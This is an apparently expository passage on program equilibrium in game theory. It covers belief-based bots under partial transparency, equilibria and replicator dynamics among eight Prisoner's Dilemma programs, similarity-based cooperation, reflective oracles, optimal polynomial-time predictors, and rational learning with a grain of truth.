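TauDupocBot looks for proofs about what a program would do if that program were certain of facing TauDupocBot, but the program's actual belief may be quite different. Suppose both players submit TauDupocBot, player 1 with a caution of 0.5 and player 2 with a caution of 0.8. Player 1's belief correctly assigns probability 1 to player 2's program. Player 2's belief assigns 0.6 to player 1's program and 0.4 to DefectBot.

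For large k, two such programs would cooperate if each were certain which program it faced, for the same reason that two DupocBots cooperate. Player 1's program finds the proof and cooperates. Player 2's program reaches a total of only 0.6 and defects, so player 1 gets −1 even though it identified its opponent exactly.

A program could avoid this mistake by computing what the opponent does with the belief the opponent actually receives. That belief, τ_2(p1), depends only on player 1's own program. If player 1 builds the map τ_2 into the program, the program can compute the opponent's belief from its own code, even though it can't determine which program the opponent is. What the opponent does with that belief may still depend on what player 1's program does, so the reasoning remains circular.

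Duclaux and colleagues address only the simpler question. Their general recipe turns an ordinary program into one that takes a belief as input. Whenever the new program checks another program, it assumes that the other program is certain which program it faces. If the new program is itself certain, it has only one candidate to consider, so it acts like the original, provided α is above 0. Two such programs may still check each other, in which case neither can be defined without the other, so the Lean code includes a construct that defines both together.

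Economists have a more general way to represent beliefs about beliefs. A player's first-order belief is a probability distribution over the facts that matter, such as the payoffs. *Data as Commodity* (2025) defines a second-order belief as a joint distribution over those facts and the other players' first-order beliefs. A third-order belief also covers the others' second-order beliefs, and the hierarchy continues in this way without end.

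John Harsanyi's notion of a type gives a short description of this hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. A type is a probability distribution over the facts and the other players' types. The definition is circular, like two programs that refer to each other, but it works. Suppose Ann's type gives probability 0.7 to Bob being of type b, and type b gives probability 0.4 to Ann's actual type. Then Ann believes with probability at least 0.7 that Bob gives her actual type a probability of 0.4, and the same numbers determine every higher level. Siniscalchi notes in *Epistemic Game Theory* (2007) that Harsanyi considered this ease of representing beliefs about beliefs the main strength of types.

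Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal space that contains every such hierarchy. *Data as Commodity* calls it the correct general answer but useless for computation, because even the second level consists of distributions over a continuum. *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* (2006) shows that no universal space exists if every set of possible states must have a probability. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* extends types to players whose reasoning stops after finitely many levels. TauDupocBot's reasoning is even shallower, since it considers only one possible belief for each opponent.

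Adding more levels of beliefs about beliefs would not by itself produce cooperation. When a player with a Harsanyi type considers switching actions, it expects the opponent's type, and therefore the opponent's action, to stay the same. Defecting is then best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the players believe about each other's beliefs. A transparency map makes cooperation possible because a player who switches programs also changes the opponent's belief.

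### Equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues calculated which equilibria exist when players choose from eight programs. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four run the opponent against fixed programs:

- TitForTatBot copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
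- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with an auxiliary program that simulates the opponent.

Under full transparency and for large k, the row program takes these actions against the column program:

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
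| **CooperateBot** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **DefectBot** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **TitForTatBot** | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| **DBot** | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **OBot** | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **EBot** | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **DupocBot** | C | D | C | D* | D | D* | C | D |
| **CupodBot** | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

The two asterisks mark undecided cases. DBot and EBot cooperate with DupocBot, but DupocBot can prove this only by proving that one of its own searches fails. The main analysis assumes that no such proof fits within DupocBot's limit.

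If players may choose programs at random, the game has 21 extreme equilibria. These are the corner points of the set of all equilibria, and mixing them in suitable ways gives the rest. They fall into three groups:

| Strategies that either player can use | Extreme equilibria | Probability of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot; or 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot; or 2/3 TitForTatBot and 1/3 DupocBot; or 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DupocBot | 16 | 1 | 2 |
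| 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| DefectBot; or 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot | 4 | 0 | 0 |

At the fractions in the cooperative group, exploitation earns no more than cooperation. Against 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot, for instance, DefectBot earns 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as a cooperator. If DupocBot's share were any smaller, DefectBot would earn more.

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with probability at least 1/9. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can't sustain cooperation without it. If CooperateBot has probability c and TitForTatBot has the rest, DefectBot earns 3c. Mutual cooperation earns 2, so c can be at most 2/3 in equilibrium. But OBot cooperates with CooperateBot and exploits TitForTatBot, so it earns 2c + 3(1 − c) = 3 − c, which is more than 2 unless c is 1.

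In the middle group, EBot exploits CooperateBot, OBot exploits EBot, and OBot earns nothing against itself. At the stated probabilities, these gains and losses balance, so each of the three programs earns 1.5.

### Which equilibrium a population reaches

A list of equilibria doesn't determine which one players will reach. Duclaux and colleagues approach this question with replicator dynamics, a model of a large population whose members meet at random. If x_i is the share of program i, f_i its average payoff and f the average payoff of the whole population, then x_i changes at the rate

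x_i(f_i − f).

Programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 starting populations, drawn uniformly at random, ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived, and DupocBot's final share was never below 15%.

DupocBot has an advantage even where most programs defect. It earns as much against DefectBot as DefectBot earns against itself, and it earns 2 whenever it meets another DupocBot.

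The result depends somewhat on the available programs. Removing CupodBot doesn't change it. Adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with everything except DupocBot, lowers the share of populations that reach full cooperation to 97.5%. DefectBot scores 3 against DupocTrollBot and DupocBot scores 0, so a population with very little DupocBot can stay near full defection for a long time. If CIMCIC and a similar program, DIMDID, are also added, every population reaches full cooperation again, because DupocTrollBot cooperates with CIMCIC.

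The undecided cases affect the results to a similar degree. If DupocBot does find the missing proofs, it cooperates with DBot and EBot, two more partially cooperative equilibria appear, and 95.9% of the populations reach full cooperation.

These percentages measure how often a random mixture of the chosen programs leads to cooperation. They don't estimate what programmers would do, because programmers can write other programs and have no reason to begin with a random mixture.

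### Lowering the transparency

For partial transparency, each of the eight programs has a version that takes a belief and votes as TauDupocBot does. It adds up the probabilities of the opponents with which the original program would cooperate, and cooperates if the total is at least α. The transparency map gives program q a probability proportional to

exp(−d(p, q)/T)

when the opponent submits p. Here d(p, q) is the distance between the two programs, and T controls how blurred the belief is. As T approaches 0, all the probability goes to p, and as T grows, the belief approaches an even spread over the eight programs.

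Duclaux and colleagues use two distances between programs. The behavioral distance is the number of opponents against which two programs act differently. It is 1 between DBot and EBot, and 8 between CooperateBot and DefectBot. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the longer program.

To compare the two, they define a transparency level t from 0 to 1. Suppose all eight programs are equally likely, and someone sees one program drawn at random from the belief. Then t is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent that this draw removes on average:

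t = 1 − H(B | S)/log₂ 8,

where B is the opponent's program, S is the draw, and H(B | S) is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

They searched for equilibria at steps of 0.01 in t. Full cooperation first appears at these levels:

| Caution α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral distance | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Syntactic distance | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

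At or above each threshold, all the simulated populations reach full cooperation. Below it, they end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low behavioral transparency. In those ranges, they keep cycling among four programs and cooperate about 20% of the time.

The change at a threshold is abrupt. With behavioral distance and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, while at t = 0.48 every population cooperates fully. The table of actions lets us trace this jump to a single program.

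At a level of about 0.472, a program that faces the new version of TitForTatBot receives a belief that assigns probabilities of about 0.645 to TitForTatBot, 0.11 each to DupocBot and EBot, and 0.045 each to CooperateBot and DBot. The other three programs share the rest. DupocBot would cooperate with TitForTatBot, CooperateBot and itself, whose probabilities total 0.645 + 0.045 + 0.11 = 0.80.

Just below this level, the total is less than 0.8, so TauDupocBot defects, while TitForTatBot's version still cooperates with it. A player in a pair of cooperating TitForTatBots can therefore switch to TauDupocBot and get 3 instead of 2. Just above this level, TauDupocBot cooperates as well, and the pair of TitForTatBots becomes an equilibrium. Two TauDupocBots still defect against each other at that point, because the belief each receives assigns a probability of only about 0.72 to programs with which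 DupocBot would cooperate. They start to cooperate at a level of about 0.58.

The thresholds therefore depend on which other programs resemble TitForTatBot and DupocBot. They also depend on the voting rule. With either distance, the opponent's actual program has the highest probability in the belief whenever t is above 0, so a program that assumed it was facing the most likely candidate would identify its opponent and could then act as under full transparency. This is possible because a program receives all the probabilities, while t measures what one random draw from the belief reveals.

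Every deviation in these experiments is detectable when t is above 0, because each program produces a different belief. Cooperation still fails below the thresholds because the voting programs don't make enough use of the differences in belief.

More transparency doesn't always increase cooperation. Suppose DupocBot finds the missing proofs in the undecided cases. High transparency then still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency and disappear at intermediate ones. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more informative maps support more cooperation in general. They see the experiments as a reason to limit what AI systems can learn about each other when their task is to check each other's work.

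### Programs that receive only a similarity score

A single number can be enough for cooperation. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study programs whose only input is a measure of how different the two programs are. In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold θ, and the program cooperates if the reported difference is at most θ. The report that player i's program receives is

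|θ_1 − θ_2| + Z_i,

where Z_i is random noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the true difference is 1/4. Player 1's program cooperates if the noise is at most 1/4, so with probability 1/4, and player 2's program cooperates with probability 1/2.

If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers theirs to 1 − s, for some s up to 1/2. Player 1's program now cooperates with probability 1 − 2s, once because the threshold is lower and once because the difference is larger. Player 2's program cooperates with probability 1 − s. In Tennenholtz's Prisoner's Dilemma player 1 then expects

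3(1 − s) − (1 − 2s) = 2 − s,

which is less than 2. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because it makes the opponent defect more often and player 1's program already always cooperates. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium.

The same is true of any pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1, although lower thresholds lead to less cooperation. If both thresholds are 0.3, each program cooperates 30% of the time. Thresholds of 0 or less give mutual defection.

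The shape of the noise matters too. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve, and cooperating gives the other player 2 instead of 3. In equilibrium the thresholds are equal and never above the peak of the curve, so each program cooperates at most half the time.

A folk theorem holds for similarity scores, as it does for full transparency. For any outcome that gives both players more than their minimax values, some measure of difference makes it an equilibrium outcome. The proof uses a measure that equals 0 when both players submit the intended programs and 1 when either deviates. Each program plays its part of the outcome at 0 and punishes at 1. The measure thus makes the comparison that CliqueBot makes in its own code, and it needn't have much to do with similarity. It can be 0 for two programs that play different strategies and large for two identical programs.

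More natural similarity measures rule out uneven outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the measure treats the players alike, that no program counts as more similar to a given program than its own copy, and that high scores give no information about what a program does. The base game must also be symmetric and additively separable, as the Prisoner's Dilemma is. Under these conditions, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them, because a player who got less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. Tennenholtz's theorem, by contrast, also allows the split of 2.5 and 0.5.

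Finding such an equilibrium by trial and error is hard, because cooperating with similar programs benefits a program only if its opponent already does the same. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation gives each player −1 and full defection gives −5. The networks took turns learning to respond to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection.

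The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks, which taught it to cooperate at low scores and defect at high ones. The networks cooperated almost fully at first, but quickly unlearned some of this once each began to adapt to the other. Of 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff was about −2.77. Random networks are easy to tell apart from copies, so this pretraining may leave a network too willing to cooperate with an opponent that is only somewhat similar and has learned to exploit it.

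## Reflective oracles and Nash equilibrium

A transparency map can give a program a belief that doesn't match what its opponent does. The reflective oracle that Fallenstein and colleagues introduced gives every program accurate probabilities for what other programs do, even when those programs consult the same oracle. The forum post *Probabilistic oracle machines and Nash equilibria* credits Christiano with suggesting this kind of oracle in a comment.

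### What the oracle answers

The players' programs can toss coins and consult an oracle O. A question to O names a machine M and a threshold t between 0 and 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above t. M may itself consult O. Suppose that M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, and write P(M) for the probability that it outputs 1. The oracle is reflective if it follows three rules for every such M and every fraction t:

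- If P(M) > t, it answers 1, for "yes".
- If P(M) < t, it answers 0, for "no".
- If P(M) = t, it may give either answer, with any probabilities.

It draws random answers independently, even when a program repeats a question.

A program that asks about itself and does the opposite might seem to make such an oracle impossible. This is the liar machine:

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2).

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that P(M) = 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, P(M) would be above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time and x would be 1. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time and x would be 0. Only x = 1/2 is consistent, because P(M) then equals the threshold, where the oracle may randomize. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer this question with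 a fair coin toss.

The oracle still gives accurate information about the liar machine, because it always answers 1 at a threshold of 0.49 and 0 at 0.51. A program can find any P(M) to any desired precision by asking about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, halving the interval each time. If a threshold equals P(M), either answer leaves P(M) at the edge of the remaining interval.

Some machines may never halt. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a definition in which each machine has a number between the probability that it outputs 1 and the probability that it doesn't output 0. The oracle answers as if this number were the probability that the machine outputs 1. For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the number is between 0.3 and 0.5. The oracle thus serves the same purpose as the rule that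 assigns default actions in other program games.

### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof starts with a guess that assigns an answer probability to every question and an output probability to every machine. The guess describes a reflective oracle if it meets two conditions. First, each answer must follow the three rules, given the guessed output probabilities. Second, each machine's output probability must fit its next step. For example, if the machine tosses a fair coin, its output probability must be the average of its output probabilities after heads and after tails. If it consults the oracle, the guessed answer probabilities weight the average.

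Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used to prove that equilibria exist, guarantees that some guess passes. If a rule assigns each guess a set of permitted revisions, then under certain conditions some guess is among its own permitted revisions. One condition is that each set be convex, meaning it contains every average of its members.

Randomized answers make the sets convex. For the liar machine, the rule revises a guess x to 1 if x is below 1/2 and to 0 if x is above 1/2. At x = 1/2, the rule permits every value from 0 to 1, so the guess can stay at 1/2. If 0 and 1 were the only permitted values, every guess would have to change.

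Nash's theorem is enough to show that a reflective oracle exists for a finite list of n questions if their machines consult the oracle only about questions on the list, at most B times each. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions. Each question has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. That player gets t for playing 0 and an average of P(M) for playing 1, so the player's best response follows the oracle's rules.

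A machine that consults the oracle several times needs independent answers, so each main player has B copies. Another B players play a version of Matching Pennies against the copies, which forces each copy to use the main player's probability. The game for the liar machine's question has three players. Any method that finds a Nash equilibrium of the game also finds answers to the questions.

### An agent that asks one question

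Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent. A world program W simulates the agent and its surroundings, and outputs what happens. For example, the agent might receive $20 in W if it chooses action 0 and $15 if it chooses action 1. W(a) is the same world with the agent's output replaced by a. A function u assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. This is causal decision theory, which compares actions by what each would cause with everything else in the world left alone.

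The agent can't simply run W(0) and W(1) many times, because the world may contain another agent that does the same, and the two would run each other forever. It asks the oracle about a machine E instead. E runs W(0) and W(1) once each and outputs 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2.

On average, this is above 1/2 if action 1 is better, below 1/2 if action 0 is better, and exactly 1/2 if they are equally good. The agent's entire program is therefore

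A = O(E, 1/2).

In the example, let the utility be the number of dollars divided by 20. E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets $20.

If the world contains other agents of this kind, E runs their programs too, but each only queries the oracle once and then halts. The programs still refer to each other's code in a circle, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then the better of those with the third, and so on.

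W can also begin by choosing at random among several possible worlds. An agent can therefore have a belief about which program it faces, and the answer to the same single question reflects that belief.

### Why the agents play a Nash equilibrium

Suppose the world contains n such agents, each with two actions. Agent i asks about its own machine E_i. Let s_i be the probability that agent i plays 1, and let d_i be the expected utility it gains by playing 1 instead of 0, given the other agents' probabilities. Then P(E_i) = (1 + d_i)/2, and the proof takes three steps:

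1. The oracle's answers about E_i at threshold 1/2 follow the rules exactly when s_i is 1 if d_i > 0, s_i is 0 if d_i < 0, and s_i is anything if d_i = 0.
2. This is also the condition for s_i to be a best response, because a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest expected utility.
3. The agents therefore play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to all n questions follow the rules.

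Every Nash equilibrium of a game with fixed, rational payoffs also comes from some reflective oracle. Given an equilibrium, let the oracle answer 1 to agent i's question with probability s_i. The machines E_1, …, E_n consult the oracle only about each other, so by step 3 these answers follow the rules however the oracle answers other questions. The existence proof still works with these answers fixed in advance, and it supplies the remaining answers.

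In Matching Pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and let winning have utility 1 and losing 0. Suppose player 1 plays heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Player 1, who wants to match, expects q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so

P(E_1) = (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q.

Player 2, who wants to differ, expects 1 − p from heads and p from tails, so

P(E_2) = ((1 − p) − p + 1)/2 = 1 − p.

If q were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1 to player 1's question, so p would be 1. Then P(E_2) would be 0, so q would be 0, which is a contradiction. The other cases fail in the same way, so p and q are both 1/2, as in the ordinary game.

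The random choice comes from the oracle, and neither agent's program contains an instruction to choose at random. The oracle can randomize because both questions are exactly at the threshold.

The probabilities change if player 1 is unsure which program it faces. Suppose player 1 assigns probability 0.6 to facing the oracle agent and 0.4 to facing a program that always plays heads. Player 2 is in fact the oracle agent and knows its opponent. P(E_1) is now 0.4 + 0.6q, which equals 1/2 at q = 1/6. By the same argument as before, player 1 plays heads half the time and player 2 only one sixth of the time. Player 2 must play tails more often to offset the heads that player 1 expects from the other program.

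### Why the agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Adding 1 to each of Tennenholtz's payoffs and dividing by 4 brings them into the range from 0 to 1. Here 1 stands for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Cooperating yields 0.25 less than defecting whatever the opponent does, so E outputs 1 with probability (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375. Because this is below 1/2, every reflective oracle answers 0, and both agents defect.

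FairBots cooperate in the same game because each one's action depends on whether the other provably cooperates, so a player who replaces a FairBot with a defector loses the opponent's cooperation. The oracle agent, however, holds the opponent's action fixed when it compares its own two actions. Another agent of this kind defects against every program, so submitting a different program wouldn't make it cooperate.

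The oracle itself doesn't rule out cooperation. A program can use the oracle to cooperate with exactly the probability that its opponent cooperates with it. It can do this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, digit by digit, and cooperating if the number is below the opponent's probability. Without an oracle, two such programs would run each other forever, but with one, both stop with probability 1. Any shared probability of cooperation is consistent, and which one the programs reach depends on the oracle.

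The two copying programs are a program equilibrium if the oracle makes both cooperate. The calculation is the same as for two ε-grounded FairBots, with ε set to 0. If the oracle makes both defect, they aren't an equilibrium, because a player could submit CooperateBot instead and get 2 rather than 0.

Changing how an agent compares actions can also lead to cooperation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions together with the rest of the world, and builds an idealized version with reflective oracles. These agents follow evidential decision theory, which chooses the action with the best expected outcome when the action itself counts as evidence about the world. An agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy can treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, which can lead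 it to cooperate.

Suppose the agent believes that its opponent will choose the same action with probability r. It then expects 2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1 if it cooperates and 3(1 − r) if it defects, so cooperating is at least as good if r is 2/3 or more. An agent that follows causal decision theory ignores this correlation because its choice doesn't cause its opponent's choice. Mutual cooperation still isn't a Nash equilibrium of the base game, so Meulemans and colleagues define a different kind of equilibrium that takes similarities between agents into account.

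### One oracle for everyone

All the machines consult the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. So when a game has several equilibria, the players coordinate on one without communicating, but nothing in the definition explains why the oracle selects that one.

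The simplest case is a truth-telling machine, M = O(M, 1/2), which outputs whatever the oracle answers about it. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* points out that a reflective oracle can answer 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, all equally correct, but with no other probability.

In the Battle of the Sexes, the oracle agents can also reach three outcomes:

| Probability that player 1 plays a | Probability that player 2 plays a | Expected payoffs |
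|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |

The agents' code is the same in all three cases. If player 1 used an oracle that selects the first outcome and player 2 used one that selects the second, player 1 would play a, player 2 would play b, and both would get nothing. Each oracle is consistent when everyone uses it, but here each would mispredict the opponent's action. Assuming a shared oracle therefore avoids the question of how separate players come to expect the same equilibrium.

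A choice between oracles doesn't help the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its only equilibrium is mutual defection. In the Battle of the Sexes, using each of the first two outcomes half the time would be fair. Averaging the two oracles' answer probabilities doesn't achieve this, because each player would then play a with probability 1/2 independently of the other. Player 1 would expect a payoff of 1 from a and 0.5 from b, so randomizing wouldn't be a best response.

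The correlated version draws a set of answers at random. Each answer must be correct given what it reveals about the others. For example, if an agent receives the answer a, it can infer that the other agent also received a, so a is its best response. The two agents can therefore reach the good outcomes equally often, for an expected payoff of 1.5 each.

These correlated oracles correspond exactly to correlated equilibria, in which players may base their actions on related random signals. Known algorithms find approximate correlated equilibria in polynomial time. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* conjectures that the same is possible for correlated oracles with a finite set of questions.

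### What computers can do with reflective oracles

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's probability of answering 1 to within 1/3. A machine could then run this program on the question of whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, and output the opposite of the likelier answer. The machine never randomizes, so the oracle must answer this question correctly with certainty. Its probability of answering 1 is therefore exactly 0 or 1, and an estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which. But the machine then outputs the opposite, so the oracle's answer is wrong, which is a contradiction. The liar machine avoids this contradiction because it receives a random answer from the oracle and never calculates the answer's probability.

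Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable. Their algorithm goes through a list of all questions. At stage k, it assigns provisional answer probabilities to the first k questions, in multiples of 2^−k, and tests them by running the machine in each question for k steps. For example, if a machine outputs 1 with a probability above the question's threshold, the provisional answer must be 1. If the probabilities pass, the algorithm adds another question and makes the earlier answers more precise. If no choice of probabilities passes, it goes back a stage and tries a different choice there.

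Because a reflective oracle exists, the algorithm can always continue along some path. Each stage has finitely many choices, so the algorithm returns to it only finitely often, and its answers approach those of a reflective oracle. However, one can never tell whether the algorithm has returned to a given stage for the last time, so a provisional answer may still change completely. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to machines with more than two possible outputs.

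Because some reflective oracles are limit-computable, access to a reflective oracle isn't generally enough to solve the halting problem. If a program could solve it with every reflective oracle, a machine with access to a limit-computable one could use that program to calculate the oracle's answer about the machine itself and then do the opposite.

A weaker oracle can be fully computable. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes one that answers questions only about machines that stop quickly enough, though these machines may still consult the oracle. By the diagonal argument, they can't have enough time to compute its answers themselves.

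### Predictions within a time limit

Another way to replace the oracle is to use the best predictions a program can make in limited time. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives the example of a bet on whether the license plate number 7614829 is prime. Someone without time to look for large factors can estimate the probability at about 22% from the density of primes and the fact that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number. The number is composite (271 × 28,099), but the estimate was reasonable given the time available.

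To make this precise, let f(x) be 1 if the answer to problem x is yes and 0 if it is no. For each k, let x come from a given distribution of problems. A program P that runs in time polynomial in k is an optimal estimator if, for every other such program Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over the problems and ε(k) shrinks to zero faster than 1 divided by any power of k. Kosoy also considers weaker conditions on this error.

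Under certain conditions, these estimates are well calibrated. For example, when the estimate is near 0.7, the answer is yes about 70% of the time. But an optimal estimate may be uninformative. If one-way functions exist, always estimating 1/2 is optimal for some yes-or-no problems, even though their answers are fully determined.

Under a suitable condition on the error, every such problem has an optimal estimator if the program also receives an advice string whose length grows like log k. The proof uses the best program of limited length and running time as the advice, but doesn't provide an efficient way to find it. The estimator doesn't need advice if an ordinary program can efficiently generate sample problems with answers that are right on average, because the estimator can then test short programs on those samples and use the one with the smallest error.

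In a game, each program's predictions affect what the other programs have to predict. *Reflection with optimal predictors* proves that systems of programs with access to predictors for each other have optimal predictors, provided that each program's output depends continuously on the predictors. The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to build these predictors, which rely on extra input called advice. The advice may have to be random, and computing it in advance may take a lot of computation or even be impossible for any ordinary program.

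*Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* applies this to players who choose the action with the highest predicted utility. The games come from a distribution, and each player has a fixed number of actions. Let u_i be player i's utility. For every alternative program A with somewhat tighter limits on its resources than player i has,

E[u_i when player i follows its predictions] ≥ E[u_i when player i uses A] − error,

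with the other players' behavior unchanged and an error that shrinks towards zero as k grows. This is an approximate Nash equilibrium in which only such limited programs count as possible deviations.

The guarantee applies to an average over many games, so a player may do badly in a particular one. An alternative program with more resources might also do much better, which is why the result is compatible with Halpern, Pass and Reichman's contest, in which a higher time limit always lets a player solve one more puzzle.

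It also does not explain what players would do in games with so many actions that no known efficient algorithm finds an equilibrium. A commenter on the post raised this possibility, and the reply was that the number of actions stays constant while the payoffs become harder to calculate.

The post also considers players who choose each action with a probability proportional to 2^(u/T), where u is the action's predicted utility and T measures how random the choice is. If T is 0.1 and the predicted utilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the player chooses the better action with probability 2/3. A small change in a prediction changes this player's behavior only slightly, whereas a strict maximizer might switch to a different action. With this rule, the predictors don't need random advice, as long as T doesn't shrink too quickly and the players have similar resource limits.

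Strict maximizers still defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Like the oracle agents, they compare actions while holding the opponent's behavior fixed, and even with very little computation they can predict that defecting gives a higher payoff.

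## Learning which program the opponent is

Players who meet repeatedly can learn about each other without reading any code. Each starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies the opponent might follow, and updates it after every round. In the repeated games considered here, every player sees all the actions, and each round's payoff counts δ times as much as the previous round's, with δ below 1.

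To update, a player multiplies the weight of each strategy by the probability that strategy gave to the opponent's latest action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a player starts with probability 0.99 that the opponent tosses a fair coin and 0.01 that the opponent always plays heads. Each heads doubles the odds that the opponent always plays heads. After seven heads in a row, the probability of that strategy is 56%, and after 14 it is above 99%.

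### A grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved that a small initial weight is also enough in general. Suppose each player knows their own payoffs and plays a best response to their beliefs. If each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the opponents actually follow, then with probability 1 the players learn to predict how the game will continue. For every ε above 0, their play also becomes nearly indistinguishable from that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that their opponents are rational.

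The theorem works because a player who gives positive weight to the opponent's actual strategy can't keep predicting it badly. If that weight is w, the player's predictions give any sequence of the opponent's actions at least w times its true probability. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin, w is 0.01, and the player keeps predicting heads with probability 0.9. A sequence of five heads and five tails has a true probability of 2^−10, or about 0.00098, but the player's predictions would give it 0.9^5 × 0.1^5, or about 0.0000059, which is less than 0.01 times as much. So the player must change the prediction before such a sequence ends.

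Kalai and Lehrer illustrate suitable priors with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let G_t be the strategy that cooperates until t rounds have passed or either player has defected, and then defects forever. G_∞ never defects first. Suppose a player's prior contains only these strategies. Once anyone has defected, the opponent is certain to keep defecting, so the player should too. The player therefore only has to choose how many rounds to cooperate if the opponent also cooperates, and each choice is one of the strategies G_t. So the class contains a best response to every prior over it.

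For instance, let δ be 0.9, and let the opponent be G_∞ with probability p and G_10 otherwise. In Tennenholtz's game, a player who defects in round 10 gets 3 from then on. Permanent cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so a player who cooperates until the opponent defects expects

2 + 0.9(20p − (1 − p)) = 1.1 + 18.9p.

The player should follow G_∞ if p is above about 0.1. Below that, G_9 is best, because it defects one round before G_10 does. If both players give every G_t some weight, they eventually either cooperate forever or defect forever.

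Leike and colleagues point out that if tit for tat is added to this class, the class no longer contains every best response. Suppose a patient player is nearly sure of facing tit for tat but has just defected. The player should now cooperate, even while the opponent retaliates, to restore mutual cooperation. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, because every G_t would keep defecting and tit for tat would answer the retaliation with another defection.

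### Why large classes fail

A more ambitious prior would give positive weight to every computable strategy. This is possible because one can list all programs, but in repeated Matching Pennies no best response to such a prior is computable:

1. Suppose a program B plays a best response for player 1. If B randomizes, any action it is willing to choose must be a best response, so another program can always pick one of these actions without randomizing. We can therefore assume that B is deterministic.
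2. Let player 2 use a program that runs B on the history so far and plays the opposite action. This program is computable, so player 1's prior gives it positive weight.
3. Player 1 therefore learns to predict it, and eventually expects to lose nearly every round.
4. Tossing a fair coin would give player 1 an expected payoff of 0, so B doesn't play a best response after all.

Two players with this prior would each use a strategy that the other gives no weight. As in the one-shot game, giving all the programs a halting oracle doesn't help. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to every member.

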